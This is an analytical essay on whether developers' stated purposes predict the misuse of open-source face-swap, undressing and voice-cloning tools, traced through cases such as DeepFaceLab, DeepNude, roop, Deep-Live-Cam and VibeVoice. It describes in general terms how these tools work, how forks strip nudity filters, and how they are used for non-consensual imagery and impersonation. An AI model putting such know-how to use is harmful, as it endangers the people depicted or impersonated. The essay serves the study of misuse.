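# Can the misuse of open-source AI tools be predicted from their stated purpose?

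## What does it mean to predict misuse from a stated purpose?

Predicting misuse from a stated purpose means working out which harms, if any, will follow from a tool's release, using only what the developer had written by release day. Many developers of artificial intelligence (AI) post code or a trained model on a public website, where anyone can download it for free. They usually add a few lines about what it is for, such as research, film editing, or giving a voice back to people who have lost theirs. Other people then use it for those purposes, for others nobody had thought of, and sometimes to hurt someone.

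Open-source software is software whose code anyone may use, change and pass on, normally for any purpose. Its advocates extend this even to harmful purposes. Stack Overflow's *Can you stop your open source project from being used for evil* (2022) reports that the Free Software Foundation, which campaigns for this freedom, opposes even licence terms that ban use in torture, arguing that nobody could enforce them. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open source, accepts that freedom for everyone "means giving evil people freedom, too".

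AI developers can release a model's weights as well as its code. The weights are the very large set of numbers that training produces, and a model has open weights if anyone can download them. Whoever has the weights can run and change the model on their own machine, outside the developer's control. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (Stinckwich, Wong and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes an AI model (the architecture, the weights and the code that runs them) from an AI system, which needs further parts such as a user interface. The paper also points out that many harms arise when people deploy and reuse a system, rather than when a developer releases it.

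### From research code to a one-button app

Suppose a university group publishes a new method for altering faces in photographs. It puts the code on GitHub, a platform for hosting software projects, and the model's weights on Hugging Face, a similar platform for models. In the README, the text file that visitors see first, the group writes that the release is for research. Using it at this stage takes some programming, a good graphics card and patience.

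A stranger makes a fork, a copy of the code that other people develop separately, and fixes the installation so that it works on an ordinary computer. Someone else fine-tunes the released model, training it further on pictures they choose until it does something the group never taught it. Or they make an adapter (often a "LoRA"), a small file of extra weights that adds a subject or a skill without retraining the whole model. Finally, somebody puts the result behind a website with an upload box and a button. The customer who uses the website has never seen the README and probably doesn't know it exists.

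According to *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023), DeepNude, an app that made fake nude images, was built on pix2pix, an image system from the University of California, Berkeley. Other people then reverse-engineered the app's model and posted it on GitHub, which took it down.

The skill needed to use a tool can therefore change over time. *Anticipating Safety Issues in E2E Conversational AI* (Dinan, Abercrombie and colleagues, 2021) compares publishing a chatbot's weights with putting up a web demo of it. The weights will probably reach only people who know some machine learning, but the researchers can't easily estimate how many. The demo reaches the general public, and the researchers decide how many people may use it. If someone else turns the weights into a one-button app, the general public can use that too, but the researchers can't limit how many people do.

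*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) used data on all 1.86 million models then on Hugging Face to trace which ones descended from which. One modest IBM language model had 146 recorded descendants over five generations. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) reports that 7% of Hugging Face downloads go to models at least two derivations from the original. That figure leaves out activity outside the platform, including most finished apps.

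Developers who adapt an existing model often describe its purpose in less detail than the original developers did, even though they know the adapted version best. Developers usually state a model's purpose in its model card, a document published with the model that describes its intended uses, limits and risks. Laufer and colleagues found a card for 67% of models, with a median length of about 240 words. A parent model's card was on average roughly twice as long as the card of a model derived from it, and about 30% of derivative models had cards containing a phrase such as "automatically generated". The licence changed in 15% of the parent-child pairs, mostly from restrictive terms to permissive ones, sometimes in apparent breach of the original licence.

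### Purpose, function, demand and misuse

People discussing what a tool is "for" can easily confuse four things. The stated purpose is what the developer says the tool is for. The function is what the tool does, such as putting one person's face on another person's body in a video, regardless of anyone's reasons. Demand is what people want from that function, which might include film effects, jokes about politicians and pornography. Misuse is deliberate use that harms others, such as making non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), which is sexual or nude images of a real person made or shared without that person's consent.

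Two developers could release identical code with different READMEs, and the function and demand would be the same for both. The stated purpose is the only one of the four that a developer can change just by editing the README. That is reason to suspect that it predicts little, but it doesn't prove it, because the wording may still attract some users, deter others, or reveal what the developer actually intended.

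Misuse is also different from a defect. *Limits and Possibilities for "Ethical AI" in Open Source* (Widder, Nafus and colleagues, 2022), an interview study of eleven people involved in an open-source face-swapping project, separates harms of implementation from harms of use. Open code helps with harms of implementation because outsiders can read it, find the bug or the biased data, and repair it. It doesn't help in the same way with harms of use, because someone can use software that works exactly as its makers intended to humiliate a stranger, and better code can make that harm worse.

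Model cards can list both misuse and unsuitable uses under one heading, "out-of-scope uses". *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed the format and compared this field to the warning labels on food and toys. Its examples were technical warnings against using a model on texts shorter than 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) or on colour images. *Documenting Ethical Considerations in Open Source AI Models* (2024) found that developers used the field for tasks the model was not designed for, or tasks they considered too high-stakes for AI. A template for cards written by a language model, in *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (2026), now includes "potential misuse cases" under the same heading. An out-of-scope entry warns of misuse only if it names something a person might do on purpose to hurt someone.

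Researchers define "misuse" differently. *Generative AI Misuse* (Marchal, Xu and colleagues, 2024) restricts it to deliberate acts, excluding accidents and malfunctions. *Actionable Guidance for High-Consequence AI Risk Management* (Barrett, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2022) also counts accidental misuse, which makes sense for engineers who want to fix every weakness at once. The narrower definition works better for judging foresight, because predicting that someone will use a tool for blackmail takes a different skill from predicting a bug.

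A use isn't misuse just because it departs from a tool's stated purpose. Marchal and colleagues list "model diversion", the repurposing of a model away from what its developers envisaged, among their tactics of misuse. Their example is DarkBERT, which scientists made by training the open-source language model BERT on text from the dark web. That was a new use, but training the model did not in itself harm anyone. A use can also follow the stated purpose and still be misuse. If someone advertises an app for undressing people in photographs, a customer who uses it on a classmate is misusing it, even though they are using it as advertised.

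### The case record

Six facts about each tool make cases comparable.

| Entry | What belongs in it |
|---|---|
| Stated purpose | The developer's account of what the release is for, in the paper, README, model card or announcement |
| Misuse warned of at release | Any deliberate harm the developer had named by that date |
| Misuse documented | Harm that courts, police, journalists or researchers have connected to the tool or its descendants |
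| Time to misuse | The interval between release and the first documented case |
| Who adapted it | The developer, hobbyists, a company, criminals, or nobody |
| Restriction tried | Licence terms, filters, a delayed release, removal by a hosting platform |

Comparing the developer's warnings with the documented misuse gives a verdict for each harm, so one tool can have several verdicts. A misuse was *foreseen* if the developer named it by release day, specifically enough for a reader to act on the warning. "Could be used for harmful purposes" is too vague to count. A misuse was *missed* if it happened and the developer had not named it. A warning with no documented misuse is a *false alarm*. A common mixed result is *right harm but wrong victim, scale or route*, as when a developer warns of foreign governments forging videos of presidents, but the actual forgeries are of schoolgirls and made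 by boys in their class.

Any judgment that a prediction of misuse was a false alarm is provisional. Dinan and colleagues note that the effects of a research model may take years, even decades, to appear, so a warning that has not come true after eighteen months may still do so.

A missing warning is ambiguous too. *A Human Behavioral Baseline for Collective Governance in Software Projects* (2025) reproduces the checklist that NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, has its authors fill in. It says that authors should mention a harmful application if there is "a direct path" to it. Someone who improves image generators might therefore mention disinformation, but someone with a generic method for training neural networks faster need not mention that it would also speed up the training of generators for deepfakes (realistic synthetic images or recordings of real people). If such a paper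 contains no warning, its authors may have been following the checklist, so we can infer little about what they expected.

The dates matter more than anything else in the record. A leader of the face-swapping project told Widder and colleagues that its public statements on ethics were a response to Google dropping the project from its search results and GitHub putting it behind a login. Anyone who reads such a statement without checking its date will mistake it for foresight. Licences have a related weakness. *On the modification and revocation of open source licences* (2024) argues that lists of prohibited uses are often incomplete, because developers write them at release and further uses appear afterwards. A prohibition added later shows that the developers have learned something, and shouldn't improve our judgement of the original release.

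### Hindsight and famous cases

Once a harm has happened, it tends to look as if it had been obvious. *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025) explains that people don't realise how much seeing an event has changed their view of the world, so the event seems more likely than it did beforehand.

Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, tested how hindsight affects judgments of blame. They split 76 Stanford undergraduates into three groups. One group heard a recorded city hearing on whether to pay a drawbridge operator through the winter, in case the river flooded. Another heard nearly the same evidence as a recorded trial, in which the owner of a bakery ruined by a flood was suing the city for not hiring an operator. A third heard the trial plus an instruction from the judge to beware of hindsight and imagine other outcomes. According to Temple Law School's *When a Jury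 Easily Predicts the Past* (2023), 24% of the students without hindsight thought the city should hire an operator, while 56.9% of those who knew about the flood thought it should have hired one. The judge's instruction made no significant difference.

That experiment was small and used students, and the wider evidence on hindsight bias is mixed. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a database of replications, lists one successful replication of the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff's founding 1975 study, with 890 participants, and two failures. A related effect, outcome bias, leads people to rate the same decision as worse when it turns out badly. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, by Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, repeated a classic experiment on outcome bias with 692 participants, where the original had 20, and found the effect. The exact size of the distortion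 is uncertain, but the evidence is strong enough to justify distrusting any verdict that rests on a feeling that the developer "must have known".

Ignoring outcomes altogether would be an overcorrection. *Hindsight Evidence*, an article in the Columbia Law Review, treats an outcome as possible evidence of how probable it was beforehand. If hundreds of people abuse a tool in its first week, the demand almost certainly existed before release, whereas a single case after six years is much weaker evidence of that. The record should therefore include how long after release the misuse occurred. This helps establish whether a careful developer could have foreseen the harm, which is a separate question from whether the tool's actual developer did.

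Media reports also give an incomplete record of misuse. Marchal and colleagues gathered 191 cases from reports published between January 2023 and March 2024, and they acknowledge that covert operations and less noticeable harms will be under-represented. Their collection is useful for learning how people misuse AI (mostly, they found, with easily available features and little expertise). But because it includes only cases of misuse, we can't tell from it how many tools with similar READMEs or warnings never hurt anyone.

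### What a warning is worth: an invented example

In a hypothetical example, people seriously misuse 50 of 1,000 released tools. Developers had warned of serious misuse for 40 of those 50 and for 300 of the other 950.

| | Seriously misused | Not seriously misused | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning at release | 40 | 300 | 340 |
| No warning | 10 | 650 | 660 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Warnings are informative even though most don't come true. Of the 50 scandals, 40 (80%) had a warning, but only 40 of the 340 warnings (about 12%) came true. Someone who looks only at the first figure may conclude that developers saw the misuse coming, while someone who looks only at the second may conclude that they raise too many false alarms. A tool with a warning has a 12% chance of serious misuse, nearly eight times the 1.5% chance for a tool without one. I think this is a good reason to watch the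 warned tools but a weak reason to ban them, since a ban would remove 300 harmless tools to stop 40 harmful ones.

Hidden misuse can make warnings look less accurate than they are. Suppose only half of all misuse is discovered, and that discovery is equally likely whether or not a tool carried a warning. The record would then contain 25 misused tools, 20 of which carried warnings. The catch rate would still be 80%, but the share of warnings that seem to have come true would fall to about 6%, because 20 correct predictions would be counted as false alarms.

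Blanket warnings would also undermine the measure. If all 1,000 developers pasted in the same paragraph about possible misuse, their warnings would cover all 50 misused tools, but only 5% of the warnings would be right, the same rate as picking tools at random. A template that prompts a language model to fill in the misuse field on every model card makes this easy to do.

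## What did the makers of face-swap and undressing tools expect, and what happened?

The first widely available face-swap code came from a forum for fake pornography, so people were misusing the technique before anyone wrote a README for it. Anderson, an electrical engineer at Stanford University, dates the Reddit forum to 2 November 2017. Its members posted videos that used AI to put the faces of actresses such as Gal Gadot and Maisie Williams into existing pornographic clips. The anonymous user who made the first videos called himself "deepfakes", which became the name of the genre. He was a programmer working from home, with no special expertise in AI. "I just found a clever way to do face-swap," he said, according to the Daily Dot.

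His method needed hundreds of pictures of a face. *Deepfake Videos in the Wild* (2021) explains how such a swap works. In a neural network, a shared encoder learns to reduce any face to a compact code, and a separate decoder for each person learns to rebuild that person's face from a code. The user runs the performer's face through the encoder and then through the actress's decoder, which produces the actress's face with the performer's expression. The user then splices that face into the frame. A film studio could follow the same steps to put a star's face on a stunt double.

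Vice's *Deepfakes Were Created As a Way to Own Women's Bodies* recounts that by mid-January 2018, forum members had made FakeApp, which let people who couldn't program run the algorithm. The forum had 15,000 members that month, according to The Next Web (2018). Vice's *The toxic online culture of AI assisted porn* reports that users moved from targeting celebrities to targeting private people, including their high-school girlfriends. Reddit banned the forum in February 2018. Many members then moved to a site called Mr. Deepfakes, which *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026) describes as a place to watch the videos and a forum for the people making them.

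### Two projects from the same code

By then other programmers had copied the code to GitHub. In an early README for Faceswap, the best known of these copies, the developers described it as a tool for recognising and swapping faces in pictures and videos, and set no ethical conditions. Under the heading "For haters" they wrote "Sorry, no time for that", and they said they had named their GitHub account after the Reddit user "because all glory go to /u/deepfakes".

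A later Faceswap README opens with a manifesto. The developers wrote that "Faceswap is not for creating porn", changing faces without consent, or hiding that a face had been changed. They gave its purposes as experimenting with AI, social or political commentary, and films, and they promised "a zero tolerance approach" to unethical users. They also toned down the tribute to the Reddit user, now saying they "wanted to recognize the original author", but kept the line about having no time for haters.

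The manifesto describes misuse that its writers had already seen. They recalled that people had "immediately" used the original code to make pornography, and acknowledged that some people were "doing horrible things with similar software". In this version, they were troubled that faceswap "can be used" unethically. In the version that the publisher Packt later printed, in *A manifesto for the ethical use of deepfakes*, the sentence instead says that Faceswap "has been used in unethical and disreputable ways".

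DeepFaceLab began in 2018 as a fork of faceswap, but its developers took a very different attitude to pornography. Their paper, *DeepFaceLab* (Petrov, Gao and colleagues, 2020), gave three purposes for the tool: entertainment, public awareness of fake videos, and realistic fakes for researchers who build detectors. It warned that people might use deepfakes for "misinformation, manipulation, harassment, and persuasion", but its introduction doesn't mention pornography.

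The tool served some of its stated purpose. The developers' fakes went into the data for a million-dollar detection contest run by Facebook and Microsoft, and artists' videos made with the tool drew more than 100 million views. Petrov and colleagues were also proud of how little skill the tool took, comparing it to a point-and-shoot camera. They reported that it ran on a graphics card with only 2 GB of memory.

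However, anyone who wanted to learn the software had to go to a pornography site. Vice's *It Takes 2 Clicks to Get From 'Deep Tom Cruise' to Vile Deepfake Porn* found that the project's GitHub page linked repeatedly to Mr. Deepfakes for the main guide, collections of celebrity faces, and discussion of improvements. The page called it "the biggest NSFW English community" ("not safe for work", a label for sexual material). The site's operator was also listed online, under a pseudonym, as an author of the 2020 paper. Kunlin Liu, the researcher who submitted the paper, told Vice that the operator had contributed to the project by running a huge forum about it, but had not contributed to the paper.

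Nikolay Chervoniy, another of the developers, told Vice that "how people use that tool is not our responsibility". He said that the project had never been affiliated with pornography and that it kept the links because the forum had the most complete guide. Vice's reporters also saw chats in which he solved technical problems for people who were clearly making non-consensual pornography. In 2020, the links on the project's GitHub page would have been more useful for predicting the tool's use than the purposes stated in its paper.

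DeepFaceLab's developers claimed that more than 95% of deepfake videos were made with it, a figure that Vice could not verify. *Towards Understanding of Deepfake Videos in the Wild* (2023) put the share at 74.8% among the generation methods it identified. A 2019 count by the company Deeptrace, cited by both Vice and the face-swap interview study, found that 96% of deepfake videos online were non-consensual pornography. If the developers' 95% and Deeptrace's 96% described the same set of videos, at least 91% would be non-consensual pornography made with DeepFaceLab, since at most 5% could come from other tools and at most 4% could be other content. The 91% isn't an estimate, because the two figures come from different counts, but anyone who believed both had to conclude that the tool was mainly used for abuse.

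Comparing the two projects gives only weak evidence that the manifesto kept abusers away from faceswap. DeepFaceLab also promised better fakes for less work, which would attract pornographers whatever either README contained.

Mr. Deepfakes closed in May 2025. CBS News (2025) reports that the site had lost a company it depended on. Ars Technica (2025) noted at the time that DeepFaceLab's GitHub page, frozen since the previous November, was still available for anyone to copy.

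### A general method and an undressing app

Face-swapping took hours or days of computing in 2019. That year an anonymous programmer calling himself Alberto began selling DeepNude, which turned a photo of a clothed woman into a fake nude in about 30 seconds. Vice's *This Horrifying App Undresses a Photo of Any Woman With a Single Click* gives the launch date as 23 June, although The Next Web (2019) puts it in March.

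Alberto told Vice that he had built the app on pix2pix, which researchers at Berkeley published in 2017. Pix2pix learns from examples to turn one kind of picture into another. Alberto had seen this type of network turn a daytime photo into a night-time one and realised that it could turn "a dressed photo into a nude one". The idea reminded him of advertisements for X-ray glasses in the old magazines he had read as a child.

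The app's creator took several deliberate steps to turn the general method into the app. He collected more than 10,000 nude photos of women and trained separate networks on them to find the clothes, mask them, estimate the anatomy underneath, and draw the result. Then he packaged the networks as a program that people could use without technical skill. The app worked only on women, and when Vice's reporters gave it a photo of a man, it drew a vulva on him. The creator said this was because nude pictures of women were easier to find.

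He told Vice, without being asked, that he had wondered, "Is this right? Can it hurt someone?" He reasoned that anybody could get the same result in Photoshop after a few hours of tutorials, and that "if I don't do it, someone else will do it in a year". As precautions, he put a large watermark across the free version's pictures and a stamp reading "FAKE" on the paid version's, but paying $50 removed the watermark, and anyone could crop out the stamp.

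Vice published its report on 26 June, and Alberto withdrew the app the next day. In a statement quoted in Sophos' *50 deepnude app undresses women with a single click* (2019), he wrote that if 500,000 people used it, "the probability that people will misuse it will be too high". Poynter (2019) reports that the developers had not expected the app to become so popular. Alberto wrote as if only a fraction of customers might misuse the app, but it had only one function. Probably few customers would have asked for a woman's consent first, and using the app without it was misuse even if the customer never showed anyone the picture.

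He also wrote, "Surely some copies of DeepNude will be shared on the web," and he was right. The Register (2019) found programmers trying to reverse-engineer the app within days, some to improve it and others to release it as open source. One copy on GitHub was described in its README as "a work-in-progress open-source reimplementation". GitHub removed several copies in July. A spokesperson told Motherboard, Vice's technology site, that the company acted on reports of abuse but did not look for such projects itself.

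GitHub applied a rule against posting pornographic or obscene content, which fit awkwardly because the code produces such content only when someone runs it. In 2024, GitHub's *A policy proposal on our approach to deepfake tools and responsible AI* proposed a rule about the tools themselves. Thalen's *GitHub bans copies of 'DeepNude' app that undresses women in photos* reported at the time that the copies kept spreading elsewhere.

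Demand also continued after DeepNude shut down. Indicator's *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year* counted 1.98 million visits to the main address of the undressing site Clothoff in October 2025, more than twice its monthly average from December 2024 to May 2025. Such sites need not contain any of DeepNude's code, since Alberto had already shown that the business was possible.

The pix2pix paper could have warned in 2017 that its method might be used to undress strangers in pictures, but that would have been one guess among dozens. Advertisements for X-ray glasses, by then half a century old, were evidence that people wanted to see strangers undressed, and it was foreseeable that a method for turning pictures into other pictures would work on pictures of bodies. However, the Reddit forum did not open until November of that year, so there was no famous case of sexual deepfakes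 to learn from. A method this general could also be misused in a great many other ways, most of which nobody has tried.

The researchers could reasonably have left this misuse out of their paper under the "direct path" test in the NeurIPS checklist, because someone else still had to choose the nude photos, train the networks and build the app. Alberto's choice of training data turned a general method into an undressing tool. Hany Farid, a Berkeley professor and expert on detecting fakes, took a stricter view when Vice showed him DeepNude. He said researchers would have to "think more critically" about safeguarding their advances against being turned into weapons. His advice was easier to follow after June 2019, because researchers then had an example of what could go wrong.

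### What developers in one project said

Alberto claimed that Photoshop could already do this and that somebody else soon would. Both claims recur in the interviews by Widder and colleagues, who do not name the project they studied. Its first leader copied the Reddit code to GitHub. Later leaders rewrote it and released it under the GPL, which lets anyone use the code for any purpose and requires anyone who publishes a modified version to license it on the same terms.

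All eleven participants were men, mostly from the United States and Europe. They had been involved in the project for a median of two years, as developers, testers, moderators, or users. The researchers chose the project because it had taken a public stand on ethics. Its leaders helped recruit participants. The participants had probably thought about misuse more than most people who make deepfake software, and they were describing their own conduct.

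Everyone in the study already accepted that people used the software for pornography. The leaders had discussed adding a filter to block it, or a watermark to mark every video as fake, but decided against both. They argued that anyone can edit open code, so a user could "just rip it out again". One leader thought a filter would make matters worse, because somebody would publish a fork without it and users would leave for a community with no moderators or ethical rules. Others felt that forcing restrictions on people would mean invading their computers. One participant partly disagreed. He said that people who want to make such pornography "just want the end result", so a block would stop many of them even if a good programmer could remove it.

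The leaders also felt bound by their licence, the GPL. "There is no takesies-backsies," one said. A moderator thought that giving up open source would "kill the project" by ending the help it got from volunteers.

Participants gave several reasons for thinking that they were not responsible for misuse. Some compared the software to paint or to Photoshop, whose makers nobody blames for an offensive picture. Others said "this genie's out of the bottle", since the Reddit code was widely available and rival programs existed. Discussing an attempt to influence an election that had probably involved the project's software, one leader said that whoever was behind it would otherwise have used another app. Some believed that more deepfakes would do good by teaching people to distrust what they see. Others were reassured that convincing fakes were still hard to make, although the leaders were working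 to make this easier. Whether the "just a tool" and "inevitable anyway" arguments succeed depends on the standard of care that developers owe.

The leaders' main sanction was to refuse help. They banned people who asked in the project's chat or forum how to make pornography, including those who said they had consent. One leader, who had no objection to pornography itself, explained that the person in the video might be the user's wife or might be "the neighbor's 12 year old girl", and he wasn't going to spend time finding out which. Another leader admitted that the sanction was weak because people using the software this way were "not going to tell us".

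The project turned away pornographers who asked for advice, but one leader said he occasionally learned from crash logs, which users could send to the developers when the program failed, that someone had been making pornography. He tried not to read that part. "You could argue that I should ban people as soon as I see," he said, but he kept using the logs to fix bugs because he wanted to make the software better.

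Reputation influenced the leaders at least as much as principle. They made their public statement after Google delisted the project and GitHub put it behind a login wall. GitHub required them to adopt a code of conduct before it would lift the login requirement. One leader removed old pornographic images from the project's discussion threads. The leaders thought it unfair that a rival project linked directly to a pornography site and seemed to face no penalty. Asked how he would feel if someone used the software for something he disagreed with, one leader said he wouldn't "feel particularly bad about it because I'm not naïve", but that it would bother him if the result went viral with the project's name attached.

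The interviews suggest that developers who say in a manifesto like faceswap's that their software is "not for" pornography may fully expect people to make pornography with it. They are stating how they want it to be used, and perhaps also trying to satisfy GitHub.

### One photograph, then a live camera

In 2023, a tool called roop made it possible to swap a face using a single image, such as a profile picture. "You only need one image of the desired face," its developer wrote in the README. "No dataset, no training." Earlier tools needed hundreds of images, which made celebrities easier targets than other people.

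The developer, who uses the name s0md3v, first described roop as a hobby project for learning about AI. Later he wrote that it would help artists with "character animation and models for clothing". Over the same period he told users to get consent before using a real person's face and to disclose that the result was a deepfake. He also built in a check meant to block inappropriate material such as nudity.

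While he was taking a break in July and August 2023, another developer with permission to change the code put "a problematic video" into the project's documentation, and nobody told him for two weeks. He called this "a complete breach of trust" and gave up the project, writing that he had neither the interest nor the time to oversee "a software with such ethical issues". He left the code online and said people could still use it. Others kept developing it, and one fork, roop unleashed, released new versions in January and March 2024, according to its change log.

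The name of another fork, nsfw-roop, suggests that its developer, GosuDRM, wanted a version without the ban on nudity. This fork looks very much like what Widder's participants had predicted for any filter in open code. A third developer, hacksider, then forked nsfw-roop to make roop-cam, which he archived in May 2024. He also runs Deep-Live-Cam, which swaps faces in a live webcam feed so that the user can appear in a video call as someone else.

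Deep-Live-Cam certainly descends from roop and very probably from nsfw-roop. In its README, the developers name s0md3v as "the base author of the code" and thank GosuDRM "for the open version of roop". These credits don't show how much of the code came from either project. The developers also wrote that a built-in check blocks nudity and graphic content, so the tool's ancestry doesn't mean that it permits nudity. But another version of the README lists the nudity filter among the optional settings, so at least some users may have been able to choose whether to run it.

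Deep-Live-Cam seems to have inherited its statement of purpose from Roop along with the code. Roop's developer wrote of helping artists animate characters and model clothing, and Deep-Live-Cam's developers used almost the same words. They advertised their app for live shows and viral memes, though they noted that the face model both tools rely on, from a project called InsightFace, is "for non-commercial research purposes only".

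Some of that advertising conflicts with their own rules. They told users to get consent and to label every deepfake clearly, but their examples included "Surprise people on Omegle", a site for video chats with strangers, where a clear label would spoil the surprise. In one version they boasted of "Nearly 0% detection!", though users who label their deepfakes have no need to avoid detection.

By November 2026 the project had 98,186 stars, which GitHub users give to projects they like, and 14,329 forks, according to Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software. Its developers had updated it that month. The stars and forks measure interest in the tool, including interest from people who wanted to play a prank or study the code.

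Journalists saw the risk of fraud at once. Xataka On's *New Tool for Creating Deepfakes for Free Rekindles Debate on the Dangers It Poses* is typical of the coverage. The developers list many such headlines in their README, including one about a tool that "raises alarms about the future of identity theft", and they seem to enjoy the attention. However many newspapers repeat these warnings, they aren't evidence of misuse. A fraud would count as documented misuse only if someone had traced it to this program. Reports that a swindler used "a deepfake" on a video call seldom name the software, which makes such fraud especially hard to trace to a particular release.

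### The record for each tool

| Tool | Stated purpose | Misuse warned of | Misuse documented | Time to misuse | Who adapted it | Restriction tried |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit code (2017) | Face-swapping, for fake celebrity pornography | None known | NCII of celebrities, then of private people | None | Hobbyists | Reddit's ban, February 2018 |
| faceswap | Swapping faces; later learning, commentary and film | None in an early README; pornography and deception in the manifesto | "Unethical and disreputable" uses, by the developers' own account | None: the original code was already in misuse | Hobbyists, including DeepFaceLab's developers | Manifesto; a help server that bans sexual content |
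| DeepFaceLab (2018) | Entertainment, public awareness, detection research | Misinformation and harassment, in the 2020 paper | NCII on Mr. Deepfakes | Four years at most | Its own developers and hobbyists | None by the developers |
| DeepNude (2019) | Undressing women in photographs | The maker's private doubts; "FAKE" stamps | Fake nudes, by design | None | Programmers who reverse-engineered it | Withdrawal within days; GitHub's removals |
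| roop (2023) | A hobby; later, helping artists | Nudity; using faces without consent | A contributor's "problematic video", content undisclosed | Months | Hobbyists, including the makers of nsfw-roop | Nudity check; end of development |
| Deep-Live-Cam (2023) | Helping artists; live shows | Nudity; unlabelled fakes | Open: press warnings of identity theft are not cases | Open | Hobbyists | Nudity check; consent and labelling terms |

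The stated purpose of the Reddit code and DeepNude was the misuse, so anyone who took it at face value would have predicted the harm. Their makers misjudged the extent of the harm. The forum's victims soon included private people, and Alberto was unprepared for the number of customers.

Faceswap's verdict is *missed* because its early README contained no warning. But anyone who copied code from that forum must have known what it was for, so the missing warning suggests indifference rather than poor foresight. DeepFaceLab's developers mentioned harassment in 2020, two years after release, but so vaguely that a reader would not have learned that a pornography site hosted their manual.

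Roop comes closest to *right harm but wrong route*. Its developer expected users to try to make sexual images and built a check to stop them. He had not prepared for a fellow developer who could edit the project, and anyone could make a fork like nsfw-roop without his permission. It is too early to classify Deep-Live-Cam. Its developers named nudity and unlabelled fakes in the README but not fraud, so a documented case of fraud would count as a miss, even though much of the technology press had predicted it.

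## Did the makers of open voice cloners see fraud and impersonation coming?

Mostly they did. The developers of several open voice cloners wrote that people might misuse the software, and some named impersonation and fraud, but they released it anyway. The risk was already public knowledge. In 2017, Scientific American raised concerns about impersonation in a report on Lyrebird, a voice-copying start-up. Timo Baumann, a speech researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, told the magazine that people could still tell Lyrebird's voices from real speech because they sounded slightly robotic and lacked the sounds of breathing and moving lips. He expected convincing real-time copies to take a few more years.

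### How a program copies a voice

Copying someone's voice used to require hours of their speech and a new model trained on it. According to Synced's *Clone a Voice in Five Seconds With This AI Toolbox* (2019), a project released in June of that year needed five seconds of speech. In the README of *Real-Time Voice Cloning*, its developer, Corentin Jemine, describes three stages. An encoder turns the short sample into a numerical description of the speaker, a speech generator combines that description with any text the user types, and a third network turns the result into sound. The networks are already trained on many speakers, so they can imitate a new one without retraining.

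Newer systems work on the same principle. *VibeVoice* (Peng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a Microsoft model that makes podcasts from scripts. The model's encoder reduces each second of a digital recording from 24,000 measurements to 7.5 sets of 64 numbers. A ten-second sample shrinks from 240,000 measurements to 4,800 numbers, which still capture the speaker's tone, rhythm and intonation.

A language model takes in those numbers and the script. For each new fragment of speech, about an eighth of a second long, a smaller network starts from random noise and removes it in ten steps. At each step it estimates the noise twice, once with the sample and script and once without them. The program multiplies the difference between the two estimates by 1.3 and adds it to the estimate made without them, which gives the sample and script more influence. A decoder turns the finished fragment into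 sound, and the program feeds it back in before making the next.

An audiobook publisher who wants a consistent narrator, a patient who has lost the ability to speak, and a swindler impersonating someone's son all want the closest possible match to the original voice. Peng and colleagues scored how closely the output resembled the sample, and their larger model did better than the smaller one (0.692 against 0.548). They also tried to reproduce breaths and lip smacks, whose absence had made Lyrebird's output recognizable as fake. They found that removing the sample's background noise made the match worse. All of this would help someone fake a phone call as much as it would help someone make a podcast.

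The speaker's consent separates these uses, and a program can't tell from a recording whether the speaker agreed. Hugging Face's *Voice Cloning with Consent* proposes that people read a consent phrase and a fresh sentence into a live microphone before a program copies their voice. It acknowledges that someone could fake the phrase with another speech generator. A website can still require the check, but people who run an open cloner on their own computers can delete it.

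Refusing to build voice cloning means turning away people with good reasons to want it. In Tom's Guide's *AI voice cloning is exploding*, Alan Cowen, who runs the voice company Hume, said his company had at first avoided cloning because it "could be very misused". The company reversed that decision after many people with legitimate uses asked for cloning.

### VibeVoice's ten days

Microsoft released *VibeVoice* on 25 August 2025, according to its README. The model could generate up to 90 minutes of conversation among as many as four speakers. It came in two sizes, built on language models with 1.5 billion and 7 billion weights. Microsoft said it was for "research and development purposes only", but published it under the MIT License, which doesn't forbid any use.

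Microsoft warned that people could misuse its VibeVoice model to make "convincing fake audio content for impersonation, fraud, or spreading disinformation". The warning predates the trouble, because it also appears in *VibeVoice* (2025), a volunteer's backup of the project as it stood around 2 September. A more specific model card, now published by Bezzam in *VibeVoice-7B-hf*, rules out cloning a real person's voice without recorded consent, including for ransom, tricking people into giving up information, or getting past voice-based security checks.

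On 4 September, the volunteer wrote that Microsoft had deleted the 7B model from Hugging Face and the whole project from GitHub that day. The next day, Microsoft restored the GitHub page without the code, explaining that it had found people using the tool "in ways inconsistent with the stated intent".

Microsoft did not disclose what those people had done, how many there were, whether anyone was hurt, or how it found out. Its phrase could cover even a harmless commercial podcast, since that isn't research. But in a documentation file, *VibeVoice-TTS*, the line "Disabled due to widespread misuse" has replaced the installation instructions. This is a stronger claim, but it gives no more detail. If the misuse was fraud or impersonation, the verdict is *foreseen*. If people were, for example, making sexual recordings in the voices of people they knew, Microsoft had warned of the impersonation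 but not of that kind of harm.

Microsoft later rewrote its explanation for disabling *VibeVoice* (2025). A fork preserves the project's README from 9 December, in which Microsoft said it had disabled the project "until we are confident that out-of-scope use is no longer possible". Nobody could have met that condition for a model that people run on their own machines. The current version says that Microsoft has "removed the VibeVoice-TTS code from this repository" and doesn't suggest that it will return. The entry is still dated 5 September 2025, so a reader today would think Microsoft had announced a permanent removal from the start.

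### A generator without its encoder

On 3 December 2025, Microsoft released a smaller real-time model that starts speaking about 300 milliseconds after receiving text. It came with a fixed set of voices, stored as ready-made numerical descriptions. Microsoft said this was to reduce the risk of deepfakes and shorten the delay before speech begins. Anyone who wanted a different voice had to contact the team.

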